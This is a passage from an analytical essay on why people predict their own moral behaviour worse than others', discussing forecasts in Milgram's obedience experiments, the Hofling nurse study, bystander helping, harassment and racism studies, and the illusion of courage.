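### Did the forecasters and the participants face the same choice?

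Several disputes over Milgram's data bear on whether the forecasters were picturing the situation that the participants faced.

One explanation for the gap between prediction and outcome concerns what the participants believed. Blass (1999), in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, ties the gap to a disagreement between Milgram, who thought that participants obeyed destructive orders, and Don Mixon, who thought that they trusted the experimenter. The experimenter had assured them that the shocks caused "no permanent tissue damage". A participant who believed this was doing something unpleasant for science. A forecaster who imagined electrocuting a man was considering a different act, and was probably right that he would refuse to do it.

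To find out how the experimenter's authority looks to outsiders, Blass showed students a 12-minute film of one participant, stopped it at 180 volts, and asked them to rank six explanations for why the man kept going. The students ranked trust in a scientific expert first (average rank 2.31), closely followed by the experimenter's right to give instructions (2.40). This gives Mixon's reading some support, but the students were watching a film made three decades earlier and had no special access to the participant's mind.

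When Milgram asked participants how painful the last shocks had been, their average answer was 13.42 on a 14-point scale, which suggests they believed they were hurting someone. But a person can believe a shock is painful without believing it is dangerous. The writer Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's archive, has argued that many participants doubted the shocks were real at all. If so, the 65 percent who obeyed to the end include some people who never faced the moral choice that the forecasters imagined.

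Researchers also dispute whether the participants were obeying orders. *Shock treatment* describes a restaging in which 14 actors went through the experiment in character and behaved much like Milgram's participants. All were willing to go beyond 150 volts, and nearly all refused to continue after the experimenter's fourth phrase, "you have no other choice", the one most like an order. Someone who predicts "I wouldn't obey an order to hurt someone" could therefore be right and still reach 450 volts, because the experimenter mostly gets people to continue by asking for help. The restaging is also some evidence that acting out a situation predicts behavior much better than reading about it, though 14 actors are too few to establish that.

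*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes the most recent evidence, David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 original session recordings. They checked whether the teachers followed the five steps required for each shock, such as announcing the voltage and reading out the right answer. No fully obedient participant followed the procedure throughout. These participants broke it in 48.4 percent of their shock sequences, most often by reading the next question over the learner's screams, compared with 30.6 percent for those who eventually quit.

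The people Milgram asked to predict the results had imagined an orderly experiment with a clear point at which to object. The tapes suggest something closer to a rushed and confused session in which people stopped doing the task properly but kept pressing the switch. Kaposi and Sumeghy can't tell whether this came from stress, forgetfulness or an attempt to cope.

These disputes concern why people pressed the last switch and what they took it to mean, not how many pressed it. The forecasts of what people would do were still off by about 65 percentage points, but they may have been less wrong about people's morality.

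Full obedience also depended on the version of the experiment, ranging from 0 to 93 percent across Milgram's conditions, according to a Macmillan textbook. It was 40 percent when the teacher sat in the same room as the learner, and almost everyone went to the end in a pilot where the learner gave no feedback, as Scientific American reports. A forecast of 1 percent would have been about right for a few of these versions but far too low for the one Milgram described to his audiences.

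### People who already know the result

Most of Milgram's forecasters could not have known the result of his experiment. Many people now know it, so researchers can ask whether that knowledge changes people's forecasts.

In *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2017) showed 564 Polish adults a six-minute presentation of Milgram's procedure without its outcome. Participants then marked the last switch they thought the average person would press and the last one they would press themselves. The study excluded students and graduates of psychology and related subjects. At the end, 89 participants said they had already heard of Milgram's studies.

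| Forecasters | Last shock, oneself | Last shock, average person |
|---|---|---|
| Had not heard of Milgram | 94 volts | 161 volts |
| Had heard of Milgram | 111 volts | 203 volts |
| Actual average in the 1963 experiment | 405 volts | 405 volts |

People who knew about Milgram's obedience experiment and people who didn't both predicted that they would obey much less than the average person. Those who knew about it gave predictions that were 42 volts higher for the average person than the other group's, but only 17 volts higher for themselves, and the 17-volt difference could be due to chance. Grzyb and Dolinski conclude that people use what they know about the experiment to predict others' behavior but not their own.

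The second half of that conclusion is a little too strong. With only 89 people in the informed group, the data are compatible with anything from a slight drop in the self-forecast to a rise of almost 40 volts, nearly as large as the rise for others. The study does clearly show that the knowledge helps little, since even informed people put the average person at about half of the true figure. The paper's overall averages, 102 volts for oneself and 182 for others, count the two groups equally, although the uninformed group was five times as large. Weighted by size, the averages are about 97 and 167.

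Researchers at the same Polish university ran a partial replication, described in The Psychologist, that ended at the tenth switch, 150 volts, and 90 percent of participants went that far. The forecasters' average was about 97 volts, so no more than 64 percent of them can have expected to reach 150, and the true share was probably much lower. *Doubting the power of prestige* (Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues, 2025) reports a modified version of the experiment, and FORRT's *Replicating Milgram*, a record of replications, lists the result as close to Milgram's levels regardless of location and framing. A real rise in defiance since the 1960s therefore probably doesn't explain why people forecast it.

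The people who had heard of Milgram in the 2017 study may have differed from the others in education or interests. *Milgram shock-study imaginal replication* (Mazzocco, Reitler and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by telling a random half of its 414 participants, adults recruited online, before they made their predictions that 65 percent of Milgram's participants had gone to the end. Participants again predicted much less obedience than Milgram found, and again predicted less from themselves than from the average person. Prior knowledge of Milgram's study made no significant difference to what they predicted for themselves, but "prior knowledge" could mean having been told the 65 percent figure, having heard of the study earlier, or both, since the questionnaire covered each.

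The wording of the scenario may have exaggerated the error. The study's materials, *Basic Instructions for Participants*, tell the reader that "you start to feel uncomfortable" and then narrate the reader's own objections, up to "You refuse again." They then ask at what voltage, if any, the reader would disobey. Describing the reader as refusing three times suggests part of the answer. This could lower forecasts of obedience in general, though it is less clear why it would make people rate themselves above the average person.

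Press coverage of this paper went further than its data. Neuroscience News' *Most People Overestimate Their Moral Courage Under Pressure* and Ohio State University's *Why resisting social pressure is harder than you think* (2025) present it as showing that people overestimate their ability to resist pressure. Mazzocco and Reitler's team compared the forecasts of 414 people in the 2020s with the conduct of New Haven men in the early 1960s, and did not test how those 414 people would behave. The claim about courage rests on that comparison, though it is probably true given the newer Polish results.

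The same pattern appears outside Milgram's procedure. In two studies with 1,617 people in total, the task was a supposed biomedical experiment that ends in an animal's death, and people again expected to stop earlier than others would. Those who knew about obedience research expected more obedience from others. In the first study, this knowledge was unrelated to what people expected of themselves. In the second, preregistered study, those who knew about the research expected to stop *earlier* than those who didn't.

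People who have studied Milgram may be right to predict that they would disobey, since they might expect to recognize a test of obedience and would then have a good reason to refuse. But real pressure seldom looks like a famous experiment. People with an inflated sense of their own abilities, or "agentic narcissists", may be an exception to the general tendency to overestimate one's own morality. A study by Roksana Zdunek of Jagiellonian University, reported by PsyPost (2022), suggests that they are aware of their capacity for cruelty. Without any behavior to compare, though, it is unclear whether they are more accurate about themselves or just less embarrassed.

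### Recruiting friends for a harmful study

Forecasts of how people would act in front of a shock generator might be so far off because the situation is so strange. For *To defy or not to defy*, Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) designed a more ordinary request, then collected forecasts and observed behavior among students at the same university, VU University in Amsterdam.

A stern, formally dressed experimenter first asked each student for the names of a few fellow students. He then said that he and an Italian colleague were studying sensory deprivation, which means cutting people off from sights and sounds. He said that all six people who had recently gone through it in Rome had panicked and some had hallucinated. When two asked to stop, the researchers had refused because stopping would have spoiled the data. He now wanted to repeat the study on students, whose brains might be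 more sensitive, and a university committee hadn't yet decided whether to allow it.

He asked the student to write a message persuading the friends they had named to take part. The message had to be enthusiastic, use at least two words from a list that included "exciting" and "superb", and leave out the harmful effects. He also said the student might get paid work on future promotions. He left for three minutes to let the student think, then took the student to a second room with a computer for writing the message, a mailbox, and forms for reporting unethical research to the committee. He left again for seven minutes.

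The researchers dropped 11 of the 160 participants because they suspected the truth, leaving 149. A separate group of 138 students read a detailed description of the situation and said what they would do and what the average student at their university would do.

| Response | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for the average student | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the message | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
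| Refuse | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Report it to the committee | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

If refusal and reporting both count as good conduct, people overestimated it by about 73 percentage points for themselves and 58 for the average student. As in the daffodil study, they were somewhat less wrong about others, but a 58-point error is still too large for the forecast to be useful.

Even the actual column slightly understates how many students complied, because nine of the 14 who reported the experimenter had also written the message. In total, 123 of the 149 students, or 83 percent, did what he asked, and only five both refused and reported him.

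Rounding can't explain the self-forecasts here. By Manski's formula, at most 52 percent of the students should have written the message, but 76.5 percent did. With three options, each student who said they would report the study should have had at least a one-in-three chance of doing so. That implies at least 21 percent would report it, but fewer than half that share did.

Each forecaster picked one response for a typical student, so 18.8 percent is the share of forecasters who thought the typical student would comply, not an estimate of how many students would. A forecaster who believed that 40 percent would write the message and 45 percent would refuse would have answered "refuse". Forecasters might have been noticeably more accurate about others if they had been asked for percentages.

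These results also limit the idea, suggested by the arithmetic test, that people do less than they forecast, whether the act is good or bad. That idea fits the reporting, since it is easier to promise to fill in a form than to do it. It doesn't fit the message, because most students spent several minutes writing an enthusiastic advertisement when they could have refused with one word.

The situation lacked several features that critics blame for the obedience in Milgram's laboratory. The demand didn't escalate in small steps, the student had time alone to think, and the possible victims were friends. But the forecasters had an advantage over the participants, because their description mentioned the mailbox and the forms, and asking people what they would do invites them to consider every option. The students in the laboratory had to notice the forms and realize what they were for. Bocchiaro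 and colleagues suspect that some of the 21 who refused never thought of doing anything more, since they seemed to lose interest in their surroundings after refusing.

Some of the students may also have assumed that the committee would stop the study if it was dangerous, much as Milgram's participants may have trusted the experimenter. That would have made the message seem less harmful to them, though they would still have been lying to their friends.

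Students who complied, refused or reported didn't differ significantly on any of six personality traits, including honesty-humility, or in how far they tended to share with others in a test of simulated choices. Only 14 people reported and 21 refused, so moderate differences could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the forecasters who said they would report were a special type who would have done so, though the study can't test this directly because the forecasters weren't put in the situation themselves.

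### An overdose ordered by telephone

A similar gap appeared in a study of nurses at work, but it largely disappeared when other researchers changed the details. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*, Hofling and colleagues (1966) had a man telephone 22 nurses on hospital wards and claim to be a doctor they had never met. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of Astroten, a drug the researchers had invented. The label on the bottle gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and hospital rules required a doctor to sign for medication before a nurse gave it. Twenty-one of the nurses set out to give the dose, and an observer stopped them before they reached the patient.

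The researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses and 21 nursing students and asked what they would do. Ten of the nurses and all of the students said they would not give the drug. So 94 percent predicted that they would refuse, while under 5 percent of the nurses who actually faced the situation did. The samples are small, but the gap is large.

Rank and Jacobson (1977) reported the opposite in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders: A Failure to Replicate*. They used Valium, which the nurses knew well, had the caller give the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff, and let the nurses talk to colleagues before acting. Sixteen of the 18 nurses (89 percent) refused to give the overdose.

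The 1966 forecasts look almost perfect as predictions of the second experiment. The forecasters may have imagined a normal working day, with a drug they recognized and a colleague nearby, and judged correctly how they would behave. Hofling's nurses had an unfamiliar drug, which made the label easier to doubt, and no colleague there to say that the order was absurd. I would not take the 1966 result as evidence of how nurses generally behave, but it shows that a forecast can be right for the situation people have in mind and very wrong for one that sounds almost the same when described.

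### Harassment in a job interview

People can face social pressure without being given an order. In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) asked 197 young women to imagine a job interview in which a male interviewer asks sexually harassing questions, such as whether they have a boyfriend and whether women should wear bras to work. Sixty-eight percent said they would refuse to answer at least one question. Sixty-two percent said they would ask the interviewer why he had asked or tell him the question was inappropriate, and 28 percent expected to react more strongly, by leaving or confronting him sharply.

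The researchers then interviewed 50 women who believed they were applying for a job as a research assistant, and asked half of them the harassing questions. Everyone in that half answered every question, and nobody walked out. About a third politely asked the interviewer why he wanted to know.

The size of the error depends on the response. For refusing to answer, the gap was 68 points. Rounding can't explain it, because at least a third of the women should have refused if their forecasts had been well judged, while a result of zero among about 25 harassed women is compatible with a true rate of at most roughly 12 percent. The gap was smaller for questioning the interviewer, which 62 percent forecast and 36 percent did. That rate is within Manski's range for a 62 percent forecast, which goes down to 31 percent.

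The women in the real interview also needed the interviewer's good opinion to get the job, while those who imagined it had nothing to lose. Women reading the scenario mostly expected to be angry, but those in the interview more often reported fear. Someone who expects to be angry will predict that she would confront the man, but if she is afraid when it happens, she will answer the question and get out. Research on embarrassment has found an "illusion of courage", in which people overestimate their willingness to do awkward things in public, and the interview is a plausible example. People who are sure that they would have objected may judge a woman harshly for not doing so.

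### A racist remark

Kawakami, Dunn and colleagues (2009), in *Mispredicting Affective and Behavioral Responses to Racism*, tested what people do when the victim is someone else. The participants were 120 non-Black students. Each participant in the acting group waited in a room with a Black man and a white man who both worked for the researchers. The Black man lightly bumped the white man's knee as he left to fetch his phone. The white man then said nothing, made a disparaging remark about Black people, or used a racial slur. When the Black man came back, the participant filled in a mood questionnaire and chose one of the two men as a partner for a word puzzle.

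The forecasting group read a description of these events or watched them on video. They expected to be very upset by the racist comments and to avoid the man who made them. Only about 17 percent said they would choose him as a partner. People who were in the room reported little distress, and about 63 percent chose him.

Choosing a partner is a less clear measure of moral behavior than refusing to give a shock. A participant might find the remark repugnant but still choose the white man because he seemed likely to be better at puzzles, or to avoid explaining the choice in front of him. Rounding could also explain most of the gap. If people who saw less than an even chance of choosing him answered no, a self-forecast of 17 percent would allow an actual rate of up to about 58 percent, a few points below the observed one. The reports of mood are harder to explain this way, because people who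 predicted they would be upset weren't asked for a yes or a no, and those in the room described themselves as hardly upset.

Participants could have been hiding their distress, or might have felt it later that evening. But they seemed just as calm when choosing a partner, when hiding distress would have served no purpose.

Neither the harassment study nor the racism study asked people to predict what others would do, so they don't show how accurate such predictions are. The two experiments that did ask found errors of about 60 percentage points. A researcher could easily add the question to the interview design by asking one group of women what they would do and another what percentage of women would refuse to answer. If the second group said 40 percent, they would be closer to the truth than the first group, but their estimate would still be too high because none of the women in the actual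 interviews refused.

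## Why people exempt themselves: the information they use

Most people could guess that an applicant who needs a job will put up with a lot from an interviewer. The women who imagined the harassing interview presumably knew this too, but most still predicted they would refuse to answer. Dunning calls this "misguided exceptionalism". In his view, people understand fairly well what constrains others but treat themselves as exceptions.

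Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people mispredict their own conduct. People may ignore how often others do the same thing, give too little weight to the setting, rely too much on their current intentions, or fail to imagine how they will feel in the moment. All of these could be true at once. Each explanation implies a different way to change people's predictions about themselves, so experimenters have mostly tested them by changing one factor and checking whether the predictions change.

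### What other people did

Suppose a student hears that 30 percent of last year's class gave to the charity collection. She can use this figure to predict how many of her classmates will give this year and whether she will give too. Psychologists call this the outside view, which means treating a case as one of many similar cases. In the inside view, she thinks only about the particulars of the case, such as how much she cares about the charity and when she will pass the collection box.

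If people take the outside view of others and the inside view of themselves, learning how a population has behaved should change their predictions about others but hardly change their predictions about themselves. Epley and Dunning tested this in the last two studies of their 2000 paper. People used this information fairly readily when they predicted others, but were unwilling to use it when they predicted themselves. Epley and Dunning treat this as only part of the reason their participants predicted others more accurately.

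People have private information about themselves, so it isn't necessarily a mistake for them to revise their forecasts for themselves less than their forecasts for others. Suppose the student first thought that half the class would give and that her own chance of giving was 90 percent. Her odds were 9 to 1 and a classmate's were even, so she was treating what she knew about herself as multiplying the odds by nine. When she learns that only 30 percent give, a classmate's odds fall to 3 to 7, and multiplying by nine puts hers at 27 to 7, or 79 percent. She has correctly lowered her forecast for others by 20 points and her forecast for herself by 11.

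She can't justify staying at 90 percent, though. It also can't be true that nearly everyone in the class has such strong evidence of being unusually generous. If they all revise their self-forecasts to 79 percent and 30 percent give, what they knew about themselves predicted their behavior much less well than they thought. So a fair test has to compare the revised self-forecast with what people do, as well as with the revised peer forecast.

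The obedience studies come close to such a test. Polish adults who had heard of Milgram's experiments expected more obedience than people who had not, but the difference was less than half as large for themselves as for the average person. The reasoning above might justify the smaller difference, but it is harder to justify their predictions of their own obedience, which were still little more than a quarter of the real average.

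Ignoring base rates explains why errors in self-forecasts persist, but not whether those forecasts are too high or too low. A student who sets aside what others did has to use other information, and her forecast will be too high only if that information is flattering. The explanation also assumes that people have a roughly accurate base rate to ignore. In the mind game, people's self-forecasts were about right, while people in similar games expected far more lying from others than there was. If people in the mind game had relied on such beliefs about others, their self-forecasts would have been worse.

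### A spilled jigsaw puzzle

People are less likely to help a stranger when others are present, partly because everyone hesitates and takes the others' hesitation as a sign that nothing needs doing. Balcetis and Dunning (2013) tested whether students know this, and whether they think it applies to them. According to Dunning's summary of the study, students estimated how likely they would be to help a research assistant who accidentally spilled a box of jigsaw pieces, and what percentage of other students would help, if they were alone or in a group of three. The researchers also staged the spill.

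| | Alone | In a group of three | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for oneself | about 90% | about 90% | none |
| Forecast for others | 72% | 50% | −22 points |
| Actual helping | 50% | 23% | −27 points |

The students expected other people to help less in a group, and they estimated the size of the drop almost correctly in percentage points. But their forecasts for others were 22 points too high for a person alone and 27 points too high for a person in a group. Their estimate of the drop was also less accurate as a proportion. Being in a group cut actual helping by more than half, while the students expected it to cut other people's helping by less than a third.

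The students expected the group to make no difference to their own chance of helping. Someone whose chance really was 90 percent should expect a smaller drop than the average person, because a strong inclination to help is harder to discourage. If the group reduced such a person's odds as much as the students thought it reduced other people's, 90 percent would fall to about 78, or to about 73 if the reduction matched the one in actual helping. Expecting no drop was a mistake, but a smaller one than the 22-point drop they predicted for their peers suggests.

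The students gave a likelihood for themselves, so Manski's point about rounding a probable yes up to a yes doesn't apply, and the 90 percent is better evidence of overestimation than the yes-or-no forecasts for the cooperation game or the vote. The students also apparently considered both versions, which would have drawn their attention to the group. People who see two versions of a question tend to assume that the difference matters, so this may have improved their forecasts for others. It also makes it more striking that their forecasts for themselves didn't change.

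Jarrett (2012), in *Why we're better at predicting other people's behaviour than our own*, describes two more studies from the same paper. In one, the researchers showed students funny or boring videos to put them in a good or bad mood, then asked them to give part of their participation fee to charity. Students in a bad mood gave 23 percent less. In the other, students marked their own quizzes, and those who were anonymous cheated more. People asked to predict the results expected both effects in their peers but underestimated them. They thought their own donations would be the same in either mood and that anonymity would not change how likely they were to cheat.

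Underestimating how much circumstances affect their own behavior can also lead people to turn down help. Dunning describes a study in which people considered a service that would send them savings tips and monitor their spending. They thought it would make almost no difference to whether they met their own budget, but would make other people 17 percent more likely to meet theirs. When the researchers assigned the service at random, it made people about 11 percent more likely to meet their budget. People therefore seem to make this error when predicting their own behavior in general, not only their moral behavior.

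However, discounting the group can explain only part of the error about helping. Students overestimated their own helping by 40 points when alone and by 67 points in a group, so the presence of the group, which Balcetis and Dunning varied, accounts for 27 points of the error. Other features of the situation, such as being busy or shy, might account for some of the rest, but the study didn't vary these.

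The account also assumes that people understand how situations affect others, which they sometimes don't. Milgram's audiences were as wrong about strangers as about themselves. People are familiar with crowds that keep others from helping, but not with a scientist who quietly insists on electric shocks. Even with charity, they understand others' situations only partly. According to Dunning, people predicting who will give focus on character and attitudes, and start to emphasize the situation only after they have been asked to give themselves.

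### Good intentions

People know what they intend to do but usually have to guess what others intend. Koehler and Poon (2006) proposed that when people predict their own behavior, they start from the strength of their current intention and don't adjust enough from there. Intentions help predict behavior, but many other things affect whether people carry them out, such as whether they remember.

This account predicts that strengthening an intention will raise people's forecasts more than it changes their behavior, and that making an intention easier to carry out will change their behavior more than their forecasts. Koehler and Poon tested both predictions by asking people how likely they were to complete an online survey for a student's research project. People who read that their help was crucial to the project reported stronger intentions and gave higher forecasts than those who read that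 it was merely helpful, but they were little more likely to take part. A reminder just before the survey began barely changed people's forecasts but substantially increased the number who took part.

This is the neatest experiment on any of the accounts because forecasts and behavior responded to different things. If people were too optimistic by a fixed amount, the appeal and the reminder would each have changed both forecasts and behavior.

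Koehler and Poon also asked university students whether they would give blood at a campus clinic about two weeks later. The students' forecasts closely followed the strength of their intentions. Only 20 percent gave blood, and stronger intentions raised the rate of giving by less than the forecasts implied.

A well-judged forecast would use intentions in a different way. Let A be the share of people who will act, I the strength of one person's intention, and M the average strength in the group. If each extra point of intention raises the chance of acting by w, the forecast should be

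A + w × (I − M).

Suppose 45 percent of a class will give, the average intention is 8 out of 10, and each extra point of intention adds 5 percentage points to the chance of giving. A student whose intention is 9 should put her chance at 50 percent. If she reads her 9 out of 10 as a 90 percent chance, she is 40 points too high. Strong intentions are especially misleading about good conduct because nearly everyone means to be generous, so a strong intention is little evidence that someone will give more than the next person. Giving the intention too much weight also necessarily means giving the base rate too little.

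Later research with the hardware-store shoppers tested whether people rely so heavily on intentions because they forget about obstacles or because they think of them and play them down. Some shoppers rated possible obstacles and competing demands before forecasting whether they would finish their project. This hardly lowered their forecasts, which averaged 89 percent, compared with 92 percent when the forecast came first. In a telephone survey about other plans, people forecast a 67 percent chance of completing them, but only 31 percent did. Asked afterward how much obstacles had mattered, they gave nearly the same rating as they had beforehand (6.0 and 5.8 on a 10-point scale). On average they had foreseen the obstacles accurately but had not lowered their forecasts enough to account for them.

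This finding changes how to read the jigsaw study. People may be able to describe what could stop them but still leave it out when they estimate their own chances. If so, pointing out a constraint, for example with a checklist, might do little to improve their predictions about themselves.

The telephone survey also bears on whether students are unusually bad at predicting their own behavior. Participants aged 40 and over overestimated their chances by 38 points, compared with 33 for younger ones. This doesn't support the idea that people learn about themselves simply by growing older. However, the survey concerned household projects and leisure plans, and experience might still help people predict their own behavior when it comes to charity or elections.

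### Hopes and track records

People also base predictions about themselves on their goals. Helzer and Dunning (2012) studied this with exam grades and a laboratory task, which measure performance rather than morality. According to the LessWrong post *Others’ predictions of your performance are usually more accurate*, Cornell students each predicted their next exam score, and an anonymous peer who knew only the student's previous score predicted it too. The peers' predictions were more accurate.

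The peers' forecasts had a smaller average error than the students' because the students were too optimistic and the peers much less so. But both groups' forecasts had about the same correlation with the scores, so the peers were no better at ranking who would do well and who would do badly. Dunning reported the same combination for voting. The post goes too far in treating the peers as better predictors in general.

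Helzer and Dunning attribute the students' optimism to their aspiration level, meaning the score they were working to achieve. Students gave it a lot of weight when predicting their own scores, while the peers paired with them gave more weight to past achievement. The same participants considered past behavior, the better evidence, more useful for predicting someone else, but thought that someone predicting them would learn more from their aspirations.

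People predict their own behavior differently from a peer's at least partly because they weigh the evidence differently, and not only because they have different evidence. In the voting study, peers knew how much a student cared about the election, but they were still far less optimistic than the students themselves. If people overweighted their own intentions and hopes only because these come to mind easily while other people's are hidden, they should also overweight a peer's hopes once they know them.

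Intentions and aspirations explain the errors about daffodils and voting well, but they explain less of the donation study, where good intentions had no time to fade. They also explain the arithmetic test poorly, where student forecasters expected to cheat far more than the students who took the test did. They could explain that result only if many forecasters had intended to cheat and never got around to it, which seems unlikely when cheating took only the press of a space bar.

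The account explains why Milgram's audiences predicted they would disobey, because they surely had a strong intention not to electrocute anybody. It doesn't explain why they expected hardly any more obedience from strangers than from themselves, since people supposedly judge strangers by past conduct and by what usually happens.

### The illusion of courage

People are usually calm when they forecast how they will behave in an embarrassing or frightening situation. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2010), in *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions*, argue that calm people underestimate how much fear of embarrassment will influence them. Even someone who can picture the embarrassment may not appreciate how it will affect their behavior. Teper and colleagues used the same hot-cold empathy gap to explain why people are more honest than they expect, but here it explains why people are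 less brave than they expect.

In the first experiment, 61 undergraduates could earn $2 by telling the class a funny story five days later. Ten of the 30 in the control group agreed. When the day came, six of the ten backed out, and none of the 20 who had declined changed their minds. The other 31 students watched a short, frightening clip from *The Shining* before deciding. Only two of them agreed, and both later backed out. The film had nothing to do with telling stories, so the researchers suggest that being afraid helped the students appreciate how nervous they would be.

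The students' early answers may also have affected what they did. Four of the 30 control students told a story, compared with none of the 31 frightened ones, although both groups had seen the film by then and faced the same choice. If so, the true illusion is a little larger than the measured one, as with Greenwald and colleagues' voters.

The second experiment involved dancing alone in front of the class to a James Brown song for $2. Of 61 students with a real choice, two agreed (3 percent). Of 52 who only imagined the choice, 17 said they would (33 percent). By Manski's formula, if those forecasts were well judged, at least 16 percent of students would dance, but two out of 61 is compatible with a true rate of at most about 11 percent. The students also named the lowest payment they would accept, which avoids the yes-or-no problem. It was about $9 for the imagined dance and $33 for the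 real one.

Other students watched either the frightening clip or one chosen to make them angry, and then imagined the dance. About 12 percent of them said they would dance, which is much closer to the actual rate than 33 percent. Fear usually makes people avoid risks and anger usually makes them take more, so a general reluctance to take risks doesn't explain why both clips lowered the forecasts.

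To check whether a bad mood makes people less willing to do things in general, the researchers asked 82 students whether they would dance for $5 and whether they would transcribe two interviews for the same sum. The frightening clip reduced willingness to dance from 27.5 to 12 percent, which just missed statistical significance. It barely affected willingness to transcribe (50 and 45 percent). This suggests that the emotion matters mostly for embarrassing acts, though 82 people are too few to be sure.

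The researchers also tried to strengthen the illusion. They asked 48 people at a university gym to imagine dancing for $5, either just before or just after aerobic exercise, which tends to reduce anxiety and raise confidence. Half of those about to exercise said they would dance, compared with 79 percent of those who had finished. Nobody had to decide for real, so the study shows that people's predictions depend on their mood, but not how wrong either group's predictions were.

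These experiments have the same weakness as Teper's work with false heartbeats. Almost everyone who faced the real choice refused, so anything that made the forecasts more cautious would also have made them more accurate. The researchers didn't measure what the students felt, because asking people about an emotion can weaken its influence on their decisions. The evidence that emotion matters therefore comes from the pattern of results across the films and the exercise.

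In an older experiment by Sherman (1980), people instead underestimated their willingness to sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone. Van Boven and colleagues suggest that the results differed because singing to an unseen listener is less embarrassing than performing for classmates, and because Sherman's participants were doing a favor while Van Boven's were earning money. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the result, and these experiments didn't test them. The illusion of courage may occur only with both a live audience and a small reward.

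Dancing for $2 isn't a moral act, but the experiments matter here because embarrassment may also stop people from doing what is right. Researchers have used it to explain why people fail to step in during emergencies, voice opposition to unpopular policies or disobey an authority. This explanation fits Milgram's suspicion that his participants kept going partly to avoid seeming rude, and it fits the women who expected to feel anger in the interview but felt fear. It doesn't fit the students who heard the racist remark, because they reported little emotion of any kind. Nor does it explain why people overestimate how likely they are to buy a daffodil, since buying one is hardly frightening.

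### When other people seem braver

If people mispredict their own behavior because they are calm when they predict it, they should also mispredict other people's, since a calm person can't feel a stranger's nerves any better than their own. Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2005), in *The illusion of courage in social predictions*, tested this with two more performances, each for $5. In the first, 174 undergraduates considered miming something, such as a blender or a willow tree, in front of a large lecture class. In the second, 270 considered dancing to "Super Freak" in the same setting. Half of each class had a real choice and the other half a hypothetical one.

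| Performance | Imagined choice: would do it oneself | Imagined choice: expected of others | Actually agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miming | 31% | 43% | 15% |
| Dancing | 31% | 36% | 8% |

People overestimated others more than themselves, by 28 percentage points compared with 16 for miming, and by 27 compared with 23 for dancing. For dancing, each student guessed whether one randomly chosen classmate would agree, and 36 percent guessed yes. The finding that people predict others more accurately than themselves therefore does not hold for embarrassment, just as it does not hold for cheating.

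Students with a real choice also overestimated how many others would agree, though apparently by less for dancing. They expected 39 percent of the others to agree to mime. For dancing, the paper prints 31.01 percent, but this is probably a mistake. It matches what students who only imagined the choice predicted for themselves, and no whole number of the 132 students with a real choice gives that percentage. The paper's statistical tests are consistent with 21 of the 132, or 16 percent. If that figure is right, facing a real choice cut students' forecasts of others' dancing by more than half.

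Van Boven and colleagues explain this with a dual judgment model. To predict how someone else will react in an emotional situation, people first predict their own reaction and then adjust for how the other person differs, so any error about themselves carries over to their prediction of the other person. In the dancing experiment, a student's estimate of the payment another person would demand depended strongly on the payment the student would demand. After accounting for that, the estimate was not reliably related to how much the student thought the other person was worrying about being judged.

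The adjustment then adds another error, because people believe others fear embarrassment less than they do themselves. Everyone tries to hide embarrassment, so people feel their own nerves but see others looking composed. Dunning similarly notes that people often consider themselves shyer, more self-critical and more indecisive than others.

Under this model, people could forecast others' generosity fairly accurately without any special insight into them. If P is the forecast for others, S the forecast for oneself and d the adjustment, then P = S + d. In the daffodil charity drive, S was 40 points too high and d was −27 because the students thought others were less generous, so P was only 13 points too high. For miming, S was 16 points too high and d was +12 because the students thought others were bolder, so P was 28 points too high. On this reading, forecasts for others were fairly accurate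 in the charity drive because the students' cynicism about others canceled much of their optimism about themselves.

The jigsaw study shows that this explanation is incomplete. When the students imagined a group, their forecast for others fell from 72 to 50 percent while their self-forecast stayed at about 90, so the adjustment must have grown from −18 to −40. That extra 22 points was close to the actual change. People seem to know something about how bystanders affect others that they can't have learned by consulting themselves.

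When predicting others, people may use what they have observed if the influence is easy to see, such as a room full of people doing nothing, and reason from themselves if it is a feeling that others hide. An experimenter could test this by asking people to forecast whether they and others would dance in front of three people and in front of three hundred. If people have learned from watching others, their forecasts for others should drop for the larger audience even if their forecasts for themselves don't. If they start from themselves, as the dual judgment model claims, the two forecasts should change together.

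## Whether the cause is self-flattery, culture or a statistical effect

Many psychologists suspect that people overestimate their own charity and courage because they like to think well of themselves. But people who trust their good intentions and can't imagine being nervous may make the same error without any wish to be admired. Others argue that people know more about themselves than about anyone else, and that this alone can create a gap between how they judge themselves and how they judge others. Comparing cultures can help test these explanations. If self-flattery causes the error, it should be larger in societies that encourage self-flattery more, while an effect of having more information should appear everywhere.

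### The qualities people most want to have

If people overrate themselves because they want to be good, they should do it most for the qualities they value most, and moral qualities fit this prediction. In the research that Tappin and McKay review, the better-than-average effect is larger for honesty and trustworthiness than for intelligence, ambition or wisdom. It also stays large throughout life, while the effect for other qualities may shrink with age. Even violent criminals consider themselves more moral than law-abiding people outside prison.

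People also explain events in ways that protect their good opinion of themselves. *Self-enhancement in Latin America* (Salvador, 2025) describes how European Americans typically credit their successes to ability and blame their failures on circumstances.

In Tappin and McKay's own data, however, the gap between how people rated themselves and how they rated the average person was only slightly larger for morality than for competence. Adults recruited online rated themselves and the average person on 30 traits, using a scale from 1 to 7. They gave themselves 5.9 for honesty and the average person 4.4, but the figures for competence were almost the same, 5.9 and 4.5. Across all the traits, the difference between the morality and competence gaps only just reached statistical significance. Participants also rated themselves as less sociable than the average person (4.3 against 5.0), though they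 considered sociability very desirable.

Moral traits are both desirable and vague, so people can choose definitions that flatter them. One student may call herself honest because she never lies to her friends, and another because he never cheats in exams. Both can sincerely believe that they are more honest than most people. It is harder to choose a flattering definition when predicting a particular act, since a student either buys a daffodil or doesn't.

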